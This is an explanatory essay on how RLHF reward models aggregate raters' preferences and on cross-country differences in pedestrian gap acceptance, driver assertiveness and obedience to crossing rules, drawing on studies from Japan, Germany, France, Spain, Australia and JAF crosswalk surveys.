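# Whose preferences should an AI agent follow when acceptable conduct differs between countries and cultures?

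## How human ratings become an agent's conduct, and what a norm is

Preference alignment means training an agent to behave in ways that people judge to be better. The agent may be a chatbot or a program that drives a car. Developers use preference alignment where good conduct is easier to recognize than to write down as rules, as with how blunt an answer should be or how soon a car should brake for someone who might step into the road. The people whose judgments train or test the agent are its rater pool. People in different places disagree about what is acceptable, so an agent that pleases its raters may seem timid or rude to people elsewhere.

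Suppose a driverless car nears a marked crosswalk that has no traffic lights, and a pedestrian is standing at the curb. The car can slow down and wait, or it can hold its speed and pass before the pedestrian sets off. Raters in two countries watch recordings of both options, and both groups understand the scene correctly. Raters in the first country mostly choose waiting. Raters in the second mostly choose driving on, because pedestrians there expect to wait for a break in the traffic, and a car that stops for someone standing still only confuses the drivers behind it.

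### From ratings to conduct

Developers usually turn human ratings into an agent's conduct through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, a rater compares two behaviors in the same situation, such as two replies to a question or two paths a car might take, and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these choices like the labels in a mathematical dataset. Raters work under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

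Engineers then fit a reward model, which is a model trained on raters' judgments that scores new behavior as those raters would. Most of them use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, at first, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), to rank competitors in sports. If r(A) is the score of behavior A and r(B) the score of behavior B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

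Equal scores give A a one-half probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the rater chose, so a confident wrong prediction gets a much larger penalty than a less confident one.

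The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. A reward model fitted to comparisons can rank waiting above driving on, but no score on its scale marks where conduct stops being acceptable.

In the last stage, the agent tries out behaviors, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. The raters have usually finished their work by then. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces the statistics to Thurstone's work in 1927 and their use in language models to papers by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022.

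Work on driving often changes this method. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, expert labelers scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10 at selected moments in a drive, and at least one path had to score above 6. Such scores give some indication of whether a path is good enough, which comparisons alone do not. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) used no fitted reward model. They collected human driving in a desired style, had their planner generate several paths for each scene, and rewarded each path for staying close to the human one. They argue that simply imitating recorded traffic captures an average driver and misses regional norms, among other things. They also cite earlier work on lane changes that trained a reward model on pairs of driving segments, so the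 full method has been used for cars as well as chatbots.

### Where the rater's country enters

The formula is simple because it rests on several assumptions about raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are never circular, a single score captures everything a rater cares about, only the difference between two scores affects the choice, and it doesn't matter which rater is choosing. It also notes that practice often violates these assumptions. The last is the one that matters for differences between countries, because the score depends on the situation and the behavior, and the formula has no term for the rater.

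In an invented example of this effect, 80% of raters in the first country prefer that the car wait, compared with 30% in the second. A reward model fitted only to the first country's ratings would score waiting 1.39 points above driving on. One fitted only to the second's would score driving on 0.85 points above waiting. If the two groups are pooled in equal numbers, with no record of which country each rater lives in, 55% prefer waiting and the model scores it 0.20 points higher. If nine raters in ten come from the first country, the gap is 1.10 points. Under either mixture, an agent that seeks the highest score will wait in both countries, even though most raters in the second prefer that it drive on. Any scheme for combining preferences has to contend with this loss of the second country's majority view.

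So the raters' countries affect the model through the make-up of the pool, but information about each rater's country is lost unless the model receives it as an input. Engineers can supply it by recording where each rater lives, letting the score depend on the place, and giving the car its location when it drives. Sometimes the scene itself reveals the country, through road signs for example, and if raters judge only scenes from their own country, the model may learn part of the difference without being told where they live. Recovering unrecorded countries afterwards is much harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater; identifying them requires raters to rank three or more options.

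Outsiders often cannot check who the raters were. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that developers of major language models had almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022. Where the make-up of preference datasets is known, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes it as predominantly English-speaking, Western and educated.

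### Four meanings of "acceptable"

A rater asked to pick the better behavior can interpret "better" in several ways. The rater might choose driving on at the crosswalk because it is legal, because most drivers do it, because most people approve of it, or merely because the rater likes it. These reasons often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse.

Legal norms are the easiest to look up. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes a legal norm as an explicit rule, laid down by the state, that specifies the penalties and who faces them. A traffic code may still be unclear about a pedestrian waiting at the curb.

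For the difference between the common and the approved, social psychologists have a standard pair of terms. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they think one ought to do. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, pulled the two apart with litter. They watched 139 visitors to a hospital return to a parking garage, where each found a handbill tucked under the windshield wiper. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or strewn it with rubbish. In the clean garage 11% of visitors threw the handbill on the ground; in the littered one 41% did. When a confederate drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in plain view, the figures moved further apart, to 6% and 54%. General disapproval of littering was the same on every day of the experiment, so the evidence of what others had done must account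 for the change. (The most striking detail, that seeing someone litter a clean floor made people litter less, was not statistically reliable on its own.)

A planner that imitates recorded traffic learns the descriptive norm, whether or not anyone approves of it. A rating can have any of the four meanings. A rater who hates sitting behind stopped cars may choose the option of driving on while knowing that the neighbors would disapprove, and the dataset entry will be the same as if the rater had been reporting the law.

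### Conventions and social norms

Some regularities on the road, such as driving on the right, are arbitrary. The philosopher David Lewis explained these as conventions in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view. A convention, for Lewis, is a regularity that each person follows because the others do, where another regularity would have served as well. His full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, requires that everyone conform, expect the others to conform, and have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also want one more person to conform when nearly all do, and would have to want the same for some rival regularity if that one had caught on. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so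 on. Lewis later allowed for exceptions.

Yielding at a crosswalk fits only in part. The driver and the pedestrian both want to avoid moving at the same moment, but each would rather go first. The encyclopedia describes a similar game, in which a phone call drops and each party hopes the other will pay to call back. If one calls and the other waits, the caller gets 1 and the other gets 2; if both call or both wait, they get nothing. The crosswalk also has two stable arrangements, "cars yield" and "pedestrians yield", and a country could settle into either. Both prevent collisions if everyone expects them, but they are not equally good for everyone, and at a real crosswalk a mistake harms the pedestrian far more than the driver. Without a traffic light to show them who goes, the driver and the pedestrian can rely only on what they expect of each other.

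Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms is more useful when interests conflict in this way. On her account, people prefer to follow a social norm if they expect that enough people in their group follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough people think one ought to follow it and may punish those who don't (a normative expectation). A driver who stopped holding these expectations would stop yielding. A convention requires only empirical expectations. People's commitment to a moral norm does not depend on what others do, so "everybody does it" is no excuse for breaking it.

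On this account, drivers who would yield even in a city where nobody else did and nobody minded are acting on a moral conviction or perhaps a habit. If their yielding depends only on what other drivers do, it is a convention. If it also depends on what people would think of them, it is a social norm. When empirical expectations, about what others do, conflict with expectations about what others think one should do, conduct may follow the empirical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports an experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao in which participants divided money with a stranger after hearing what earlier participants had done and what earlier participants thought one should do. When the two messages conflicted, only the information about what others had done affected the division. Traffic may work differently from a laboratory game about generosity, but the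 result is a reason not to assume that people act on the rule they profess.

A practice can also continue after most people have privately come to dislike it, because each person sees the others comply, concludes that they approve, and keeps quiet. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri still counts such a practice as a social norm, since people do hold the expectations that sustain it, even though most of them don't approve of it. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood would not. In their rival 2013 account, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a norm exists in a group when a significant share of its members hold the matching attitude themselves and a significant share know this.

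This dispute affects what developers should ask their raters. If they ask which behavior is better, raters give a personal verdict, which is direct evidence of the attitudes Brennan and colleagues describe. To find a norm in Bicchieri's sense, developers would have to ask what raters think other people do and what they think other people expect. The usual comparison data contain neither answer. There are also doubts about whether ratings measure preferences at all.

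### What varies on the road, and four answers

In traffic, gap acceptance is the choice of how large a space between vehicles, in seconds or meters, is enough to cross or merge. A person walking at an ordinary pace needs about five seconds to cross a street seven meters wide, and a car at 50 kilometers per hour covers about 70 meters in that time. A pedestrian who sets off with only a four-second gap expects to hurry or expects the driver to brake.

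Counting on the driver to brake is a form of assertiveness, the readiness to take priority or make others adjust where a cautious road user would wait. Assertiveness is harder to measure than a gap, which observers can time on video, because it is a judgment about a whole manner of driving. Engineers sometimes reduce it to a number. *STAGE* (2026) describes a system for adjusting the style of a driverless car, with a model trained on pairwise comparisons of driving data to place each drive on a single scale of aggressiveness. A user can set the desired value while the car is running. Aggressiveness is a harsher word, but the scale measures much of what is meant by assertiveness. Taking short gaps and driving assertively both make other people brake or step back, so they look more like matters of social norm than of pure convention.

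Whose preferences should decide what the car does at the crosswalk? It could follow the norms of the place, waiting in the first country and driving on in the second. It could keep to one standard everywhere. Its developers could combine everyone's preferences and train the car on the result. Or it could follow the preferences of the person it serves, in this case the passenger.

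## Gap acceptance and assertiveness in different countries

The choice among these four answers matters in practice only if conduct differs enough between places to change what a car should do. Japan and Germany appear to differ widely. *Pedestrian Behavior in Japan and Germany* (Hell, Sprenger and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the published research and reported that pedestrians in Japan wanted a gap of about 16 seconds before they considered a crossing safe, while French pedestrians wanted 9 seconds and German pedestrians 5 to 6.

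At 50 kilometers per hour, the speed limit in these studies, a car covers about 220 meters in 16 seconds and about 75 meters in 5.5 seconds. A driverless car trained on the behavior of German pedestrians would predict that people at a Japanese curb would cross in gaps they did not intend to use, and it might brake repeatedly when nobody was crossing.

The three figures are not equally comparable. The Japanese and French ones come from a single observational study, in which the same researchers used the same method in both countries. The German figure comes from other studies at other sites, some of them in simulators, and Hell and colleagues found no study that compared Japanese and German pedestrians directly. The seven-second difference between Japan and France is therefore more reliable than the difference of ten or eleven seconds between Japan and Germany. Women in Japan wanted 19 seconds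 and men 11, a larger difference than the one between Japan and France, so a sample with a few more women could raise the Japanese average noticeably.

### One virtual street in Saarbrücken and Tokyo

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) compares the two countries directly, using recordings from a virtual-reality experiment with 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo. Each participant walked freely in a nine-by-eight-meter space and crossed the same simulated two-lane street 60 times. Cars came from both directions at a steady 30 kilometers per hour, with random gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. In 15 trials the participant crossed alone with no marked crossing. In another 15 there was a zebra crossing, where cars stopped for anyone close by. In the remaining 30, virtual pedestrians crossed as well.

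People who crossed alone accepted a median gap of 6.5 seconds in both Germany and Japan, but the shortest accepted gaps were shorter in Germany. A quarter of accepted gaps were 4.5 seconds or less in Germany and 5.5 seconds or less in Japan. Participants in Tokyo also let more gaps pass and waited longer, with a median wait of 12.7 seconds compared with 9.5 in Germany. Among people who had already missed more than five gaps, the average accepted gap settled between 5.4 and 5.8 seconds in Germany and between 5.8 and 6.2 in Japan, a difference of about 0.4 seconds. When the scene included a zebra crossing, the difference grew to one second, both for people who used the crossing (4.5 seconds in Germany, 5.5 in Japan) and for those who ignored it (5.5 and 6.5).

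The Japanese participants were again more cautious, but by a second at most. The difference was smaller partly because of the experiment's design. No gap between the cars was longer than 8.5 seconds, so anyone who would have waited for a 16-second gap on a real street had to accept a much shorter one, and participants were in no danger from the virtual cars. The experiment doesn't refute the 16-second figure, but it makes it hard to treat that figure as a fixed trait of Japanese pedestrians, since people in Tokyo crossed in gaps of six or seven seconds when much longer gaps weren't available.

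The virtual companions strongly affected which gaps people accepted. The leading companion crossed in a risky 4-second gap in some trials and waited for a 6.5-second gap in others. With the bold leader, the German median fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds. The Japanese median did not change, although the lower quartile fell from 5.5 to 4.5. With the cautious leader, at least half of the crossings in each country used a gap of exactly the leader's length. One companion's example could therefore shift the German median by a second, while the two countries' medians did not differ when people crossed alone. This would follow from Bicchieri's account if people base their idea of normal conduct partly on whoever is standing next to them.

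Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model trained in one country could predict pedestrians' behavior in the other. Their models predicted the gap a person would accept from how long the person had waited at the curb, how fast the person walked, how many gaps had gone by and how large those gaps were. On German crossings, a small neural network trained on other German crossings was off by 1.075 seconds on average, and one trained on Japanese crossings was off by 1.086 seconds. On Japanese crossings, the German-trained network was off by 1.054 seconds and the Japanese-trained one by 1.044. When they pooled the data from both countries, including each crossing's country as an input made the predictions slightly worse.

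This is weak evidence that nationality doesn't matter for gaps. The average error of more than a second is over twice the 0.4-second difference between the countries, so the test could hardly have picked that difference up. The network also received each person's waiting time, which will have reflected some of the extra Japanese caution.

Other predictions transferred less well. Accuracy at predicting who would use the zebra crossing fell from about 94% to about 91% when a network trained in one country was tested in the other. For walking paths, the Japanese-trained network transferred better than the German-trained one. It predicted German paths with an average error of 0.71 meters, against 0.69 for the German-trained network. The German-trained network predicted Japanese paths with an average error of 0.95 meters, against 0.67 for the Japanese-trained one. For people who walked straight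 across without using the zebra, its error doubled from 0.68 to 1.38 meters, which is a large error when a car is about to pass someone. All these models forecast what pedestrians will do, but even an accurate forecast doesn't determine how closely a car may pass them.

### Stepping out before the car has stopped

A second virtual-reality experiment is closer to the crosswalk example, because the pedestrian has to guess whether an approaching driverless car will yield. Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, put 15 people in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, and 15 in Sydney in front of the same simulated crosswalk. The car always began to brake at the same point. It braked gently from 18 kilometers per hour, hard from 30, or gently from 30, in which case it ran over the crosswalk before stopping.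 Virtual pedestrians started crossing early, late or in between. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers measured how far away the car was when the participant stepped into its lane.

In six of the nine, the car was reliably farther away when the Spanish participants stepped out than when the Australians did. Martín Serrano and colleagues interpret this as daring, because the Spanish participants committed before it was clear what the car would do, whereas the Australians tended to wait for a clear sign that it was stopping. That interpretation is reasonable, but it isn't the only one possible. In the Saarbrücken and Tokyo experiment, a longer gap counted as caution. Someone who walks out early in front of a distant car takes a chance on what the car will do, but also leaves more room for error.

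The sample is small, and the two groups differed in more than country. The Spanish and Australian participants wore different headset models, and 60% of the Sydney group were of Asian origin, which led the researchers to link their result to earlier findings about Asian and European pedestrians. The researchers also used a 90% confidence level, at which nine comparisons would produce about one false positive on average. Among these thirty people, the Spanish participants probably did start earlier, but it is much less clear how far this difference extends to the two countries.

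The questionnaire answers may be the more interesting result for preference alignment. The car moved identically in both cities, but the Spanish participants tended to rate gentle braking as less aggressive than the Australians did, and hard braking as more aggressive, though only some differences passed the 90% threshold. If larger samples confirmed the pattern, a reward model fitted to ratings from Alcalá would penalize hard braking more heavily than one fitted to ratings from Sydney, even though neither group had misunderstood the scene.

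### Rankings from dashcam video

Experiments like these cover two countries at a time. In *Pedestrian Planet*, Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy (2025) gave up experimental control to cover many more. They ran object-detection software on 4,122 hours of YouTube dashcam footage from 233 countries and territories. The software registered a crossing when a person moved from one side of the picture to the other. To convert pixels into meters, the researchers assumed that each person was of average height for the country. They dropped places with too little footage or too few crossings, which left 124.

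Crossing initiation time, which is how long a person who means to cross stands still before stepping into the road, averaged 3.18 seconds. Walking speed averaged 1.20 meters per second. Neither is a measure of gap acceptance, because the software did not time the gap in front of the next car. Pedestrians waited longest in Qatar (6.44 seconds) and least in China (1.61 seconds). They walked fastest in China (1.69 meters per second) and slowest in Chile (0.88 meters per second).

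Initiation times were almost equal in Bangladesh (3.42 seconds) and the Netherlands (3.40 seconds), but Alam and colleagues doubt that this means similar conduct. Dutch pedestrians have well-built crossings and clear priority, while pedestrians in Bangladesh often have no formal crossing and look for an opening, speed up, or stop halfway to let a vehicle pass. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an earlier study that filmed 546 pedestrians at intersections in Dhaka and examined this "rolling" style, in which people cross lane by lane as gaps appear. A Dutch pedestrian who waits three seconds for a car to yield and a Dhaka pedestrian who waits three seconds for the first lane to clear would have the same initiation time, though they expect different things of drivers.

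A comparison with an earlier version of the same work gives a stronger reason for caution. Alam and colleagues had first analyzed 1,609 hours of video from 133 countries:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories in the footage | 133 | 233 |
| Longest wait before crossing | Bulgaria, 10.50 s | Qatar, 6.44 s |
| Fastest walking speed | San Marino, 1.14 m/s | China, 1.69 m/s |
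| Correlation between speed and wait | −0.54 | −0.18 |
| Pair singled out as similar | Belgium and India | Bangladesh and the Netherlands |

The addition of new countries cannot fully explain the change in the ranking, because the fastest country in the earlier version was slower than the average country in the later one. People worldwide did not start walking faster between the two versions, so the measurements must have changed, through different footage, software settings or filters. The correlation changed just as much. A value of −0.54 looks like a general fact about hesitant pedestrians and would mean that one measure accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other, while a value of −0.18 is close to no correlation and would account for about 3%.

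Other details support the same conclusion. In the later version, pedestrians in Japan walk more slowly than those in Germany, at 0.88 against 1.10 meters per second, but in the matched experiment the Tokyo participants walked slightly faster than those in Germany, at 1.48 against 1.43. Pedestrians in Brazil waited 3.31 seconds longer before crossing at night than by day, while those in Japan waited 2.53 seconds longer by day. Both differences are larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.87 seconds. Alam and colleagues also found that the fastest crossings in their data were false alarms, recorded when the car with the camera was turning and a person nearby moved across the picture without crossing the road. They acknowledge that their values for some countries contradict published results.

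More footage will help with only some of this. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) enlarges the collection to 36,204 hours from 238 countries and territories, and warns users not to treat the automatic detections as human-checked ground truth. It also notes that drivers in some countries use dashcams mainly to have evidence after a crash, and in others to record trips and share them online. These two groups may well drive on different streets and at different hours. For now it would be a mistake to use either ranking to set a car's conduct in Bulgaria or Qatar.

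### What drivers signal, and what they admit to

Comparisons of drivers' assertiveness rely more on description and questionnaires than studies of pedestrians' gaps do. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws on research papers, blogs and local experts to describe the informal signals drivers give each other. It reports that drivers in India, Thailand, Vietnam, Italy and Greece use the horn very often, while drivers in Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries rarely use it and may legally do so only as a warning. Drivers in Hungary flash their lights twice quickly to thank or yield to someone, while drivers in Germany do it to show that they intend to overtake or change lanes. Drivers in Italy and Greece drive closer together and change lanes more freely than drivers in the United States and Australia,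 who keep their distance and stay in lane.

The meaning of a double flash comes close to a pure convention in Lewis's sense, since another meaning would have worked just as well. Misreading it could still be dangerous, because a driver who takes "I'm coming through" for "after you" will pull out in front of the other vehicle. Horns are harder to interpret. In India, drivers may honk in anger, as a greeting or simply to alert others to their presence, so counting honks would not measure assertiveness.

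Dong and colleagues write that drivers on a main road in China commonly slow down to let vehicles in from a side road, even when they have the right of way, while drivers in North America seldom do. They also cite a comparison of motorway entrances in which British drivers expected a car on the slip road to speed up, while German drivers clearly preferred it to slow down. A driverless car whose merging looks competent in one country would therefore look odd in the other.

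Much of this material is poorly supported. The entries on horns rely heavily on travel articles and personal blogs, and Dong and colleagues say that scientific comparisons of lights and gestures are very rare. Their tables are best used as a list of things to measure. One of the better-supported entries, a survey of drivers in Finland, Sweden, Greece and Turkey, shows why a single national score would mislead. Finnish drivers were among the least likely to report overtaking a slow car on the inside, but they reported ignoring the speed limit on residential roads more often than Greek drivers did. Engineers who place driving on one scale of aggressiveness, as in *STAGE*, would have to decide which habit counts for more, and their choice could change which country ranks as more aggressive.

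Psychologists have asked drivers about such habits for decades with the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which Reason and colleagues published in 1990. It separates unintended errors from deliberate violations. A later version splits violations into ordinary ones, such as speeding, and aggressive ones, such as chasing another driver. *Cross-cultural differences in driving behaviours* (Özkan, Lajunen and colleagues, 2006) compared 242 drivers from each of six countries (Britain, Finland, Greece, Iran, the Netherlands and Turkey), with the same mix of ages and sexes in each group. The drivers rated how often they had done each of 19 things in the previous year, from "never" to "nearly all the time".

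Before comparing scores, Özkan and colleagues checked whether the questionnaire measured the same thing in each country. If three questions all measure aggression, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others, and this pattern should be similar across countries. It was similar for ordinary violations and nearly so for errors, but not for aggressive violations, which had only three questions. Turkish and British scores are therefore least comparable on aggressive violations, the part of the questionnaire closest to assertiveness. This kind of failure is easy to overlook because the totals can still be computed and ranked.

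Drivers from the northern and western European countries differed from the others on the questionnaire's items and scales, and driving style statistically accounted for part of the link between country and accidents. Over three years, Finnish drivers reported an average of 0.38 accidents, British drivers 0.51, Greek drivers 1.55 and Iranian drivers 2.68. The samples were matched on age and sex but differed in other ways. The Greek drivers came from a random sample of households on Crete, while research assistants in Iran approached drivers and also recruited through people they knew. The Greek drivers also reported about eight times the annual mileage of the British ones. Özkan and colleagues adjusted for mileage, but such an adjustment is less reliable when groups differ this much.

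Self-reports can also be biased, and the bias may vary by country. Ersan, Uzumcuoglu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-cultural differences in driver aggression, aberrant, and positive driver behaviors*, surveyed 743 drivers in Estonia, Greece, Kosovo, Russia and Turkey. They found significant differences between the countries in aggression, errors and violations. In every country except Russia, drivers also rated other drivers as more aggressive than themselves. Some of them must be underrating their own aggression or overrating other people's. If Russian drivers do this less, Russia's results in such surveys could differ partly because its drivers answer more candidly. And if drivers elsewhere overestimate how aggressive others are, those mistaken empirical expectations would be enough, on Bicchieri's account, to sustain an aggressive norm.

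### Differences that come from the road

A formula that Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work on crossing shows how much of a national difference could come from the street. The shortest gap a pedestrian will accept is

gap = L / S + F

where L is the length of the crossing, S is walking speed and F is a safety margin in seconds. Only F expresses how much risk the person will take. At 1.4 meters per second, L / S is five seconds on a seven-meter street and ten on a street twice as wide. Two equally cautious people would therefore differ by five seconds if one of them lived on the wider street. To produce the whole seven-second difference between Japan and France in this way, the Japanese street would have to be about ten meters wider, roughly three extra lanes. Width alone is an unlikely explanation for that pair, but it could easily account for a difference of one or two seconds.

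Gap acceptance also depends on traffic speed. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) cites studies in which people accepted the same time gap more often when the approaching car was faster. A likely reason is that people judge gaps partly by distance. A car five seconds away is 69 meters away at 50 kilometers per hour and 42 meters away at 30. Residents of a city with fast traffic may therefore look bold only because researchers measured gaps in seconds rather than meters.

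People also accept shorter gaps on busy roads. In the virtual street, German participants accepted an average gap of 6.2 seconds after letting two gaps pass and 5.5 seconds after letting five pass. That drop is larger than the 0.4-second difference between the two countries, so comparing a quiet street in one country with a busy street in the other could reverse the ranking. The fine for an illegal crossing also differs, at about 160 euros in Japan and 5 to 10 in Germany according to Hell and colleagues, whose impression was that Japanese streets more often have guardrails or hedges between pavement and traffic. People in the two countries also cross on red at different rates, which may reflect the same laws and streets.

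One way to separate the influence of drivers from that of roads is to compare groups who drive on the same roads. Bener, Verjee and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross “Ethnical” Comparison of the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ)*, surveyed 1,824 drivers from four ethnic groups in Qatar, all subject to the same traffic law. Such groups can still differ in income, work and the vehicles they drive. The virtual street controls road conditions more strictly but removes the danger. No study has yet compared how drivers in several countries behave at identical crosswalks, as the Saarbrücken and Tokyo experiment did for pedestrians.

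The source of a difference matters to the developers of a driverless car. If most of it comes from street width, speed and traffic, the car needs no national setting. Under a single policy that accounts for those factors, the car will wait longer on some streets than on others, and it will behave differently in Tokyo and Saarbrücken without anyone having chosen between Japanese and German preferences. A difference that persists on the same street with the same cars, like the one-second difference between the two groups at the zebra crossing, is harder to handle because the developers can't use measurements of the road to decide whether their car should respect it.

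## Rule-following and tolerance of rule-breaking in different countries

Pedestrians don't have to judge the traffic to know that a red light means wait, but how many obey it depends heavily on where they are. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed people at three crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. In Strasbourg, 41.9% of 3,814 crossings were against the light, compared with 2.1% of 1,631 in Nagoya.

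Those percentages include everyone who reached the curb on green and so had no chance to break the rule. Among people who arrived on red, 76.3% in Strasbourg crossed before the light changed, compared with 5.7% in Nagoya. These figures are more useful for a driverless car, because the pedestrians who might step out in front of it are those facing a red light.

### How well the streets matched

All seven crossings had a speed limit of 50 kilometers per hour, no button for requesting a green light, and enough foot traffic for ten or more people to cross together. Walking speeds did not differ reliably between the crossings. The researchers filmed each site for an hour a day on six working days, counted only people going in one direction, and left out cyclists and tourists.

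The roads in the two cities weren't perfectly matched. Four had one lane each way and one in Nagoya had a single lane, but one in Strasbourg had two lanes each way and the road by Nagoya's station had three. People were less willing to cross wide roads on red, but this can explain very little of the difference between the cities. The station crossing was the quietest of the four in Nagoya, so even if nobody had crossed on red there, the rate at the other three would have been only about 2.5%.

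An earlier study by some of the same researchers compared one marked and one unmarked crossing in Strasbourg with one of each in Inuyama, a smaller Japanese city. Miller (2013), in *Culture Influences Pedestrian Behavior at Crosswalks, Study Says*, describes the sites as nearly identical in street width, traffic volume and speed limit. At the marked crossings, 67% of pedestrians in Strasbourg and 7% in Inuyama crossed against the light. The Japanese result therefore holds in two cities, but the French result comes only from Strasbourg, and Pelé and colleagues call for repeats elsewhere in both countries.

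### What other people's presence changed

The earlier study looked at pedestrians with no one near them, and the later one looked at busy crossings. Pelé and colleagues compare the two and conclude that being around others makes people more law-abiding, especially in Japan. The rate of crossing on red fell from 67% to 41.9% in France, a relative drop of 37%, and from 6.9% to 2.1% in Japan, a relative drop of 70%.

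This comparison is weak. The Japanese figures come from different cities, and the French drop is much larger (25 percentage points against 5). The French drop may also not be real. If the earlier 67% counted only people who met a red light, the matching figure from the later study is 76.3%, which would mean people in company broke the rule more often.

Comparisons within the later study provide better evidence. When the light turned green, the first person to leave set off sooner in Strasbourg than in Nagoya, but the others followed more quickly in Nagoya. When somebody crossed on red, people in Strasbourg were twice as likely to follow as people in Nagoya. The few who did follow in Nagoya set off faster than those in Strasbourg, which the researchers interpret as awareness of the risk. So pedestrians in Nagoya copied each other much more readily when crossing was legal. In Bicchieri's terms,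 one person who walks on red weakens the expectation that everybody waits, but leaves the expectation of disapproval intact. In a follow-up, Pelé and Deneubourg modeled the decision of the first person to step off the curb, who has nobody to copy, and found that country of residence influenced it on both red and green.

The Nagoya pedestrians were more obedient, but not clearly safer. Pelé and colleagues point out that annual road deaths were similar, at 5.5 per 100,000 people in France and 4.7 in Japan. National totals are a crude test because they include deaths on motorways and country roads, but they give no sign that French pedestrians' habits lead to many more deaths.

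### Japanese drivers at crosswalks without lights

Drivers in Japan have broken traffic rules far more often than the Nagoya findings would suggest. Japanese law settles the earlier crosswalk example. *NEWS LETTER* (2024), a bulletin from 新潟県立生涯学習推進センター, an adult-education center in Niigata, explains that a driver nearing a crosswalk must slow down unless there is clearly nobody about to cross, and must stop if somebody is crossing or wants to. The penalty is up to three months in prison or a fine of up to 50,000 yen, though the driver of an ordinary car can normally pay 9,000 yen and take two points on the license instead.

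In 2016 the Japan Automobile Federation (JAF), a motorists' organization, began to measure how many drivers obey the rule to stop for pedestrians at crosswalks without traffic lights. Honda's *なぜ長野県は「信号機のない横断歩道」の一時停止率が全国で最も高いのか*, an article in the carmaker's road-safety magazine, describes the method. In each of Japan's 47 prefectures, JAF staff cross 50 times at each of two such crosswalks, standing in the same position and starting to cross in the same way every time. They count private cars and trucks in the near lane, on dry weekdays between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. The crosswalks have stayed the same since the first survey, and JAF keeps their locations secret.

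In the first year 7.6% of drivers stopped, about one in thirteen. The rate barely moved for two years and then climbed steeply. It reached 56.7% in 2025 and 61.1% in 2026. The averages conceal enormous differences between prefectures, of which Nagano and Tochigi are the most striking:

| Share of drivers who stopped | All Japan | Nagano | Tochigi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8.6% | 58.6% | 0.9% |
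| 2019 | 17.1% | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| 2021 | 30.6% | 85.2% | 31.0% |
| 2024 | 53.0% | 87.0% | 67.9% |

Nagano, in the mountains of central Japan, has ranked first from the start. A road-safety leaflet from the prefectural government (長野県) marks nine consecutive years at the top. The first result evidently surprised JAF's staff, because they went back to check it at six more crosswalks, and Nagano still led. Tokyo, at 12.1%, and Okayama, at 10.3%, ranked lowest in 2021, according to SoraNews24, an English-language news site. The best and worst prefectures were 75 percentage points apart under the same traffic law, a slightly larger gap than the 71 points between Strasbourg and Nagoya among pedestrians who arrived on red.

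Japanese prefectures also change rank in how often drivers stop for pedestrians at crossings without signals. Tochigi, north of Tokyo, came last in 2018 with a rate below 1% and third in 2023 with 74.8%, according to 下野新聞's *ずっと止まれる栃木県啓発キャンペーン* (2026), a campaign page by the local newspaper. Miyagi rose from last place to fourth in a single year, with a rate of 51.4% in 2021, but 宮城県警察's *信号機のない横断歩道の一時停止率*, from the prefecture's police, notes that half of all drivers still failed to give way. Oita came last in 2026 with 39.4%, five times the national average of ten years earlier, according to 大分合同新聞's *信号機ない横断歩道の一時停止率、大分県39.4％で最下位 JAF調査、全国平均61.1％* (2026), a local newspaper report.

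Some of this movement is noise. JAF observed 9,730 vehicles in 2019, or about 200 per prefecture, and a rate near 50% based on 200 vehicles has a margin of error of around seven points either way. The Tochigi campaign blames a momentary lapse for the fall from 74.8% to 67.9% in 2024, but that drop could easily be chance. With only two crosswalks in each prefecture, repainting or a new school nearby could also change the result. The main findings still hold, because Tochigi's rise is far too large to be chance and the national average is based on 94 crosswalks.

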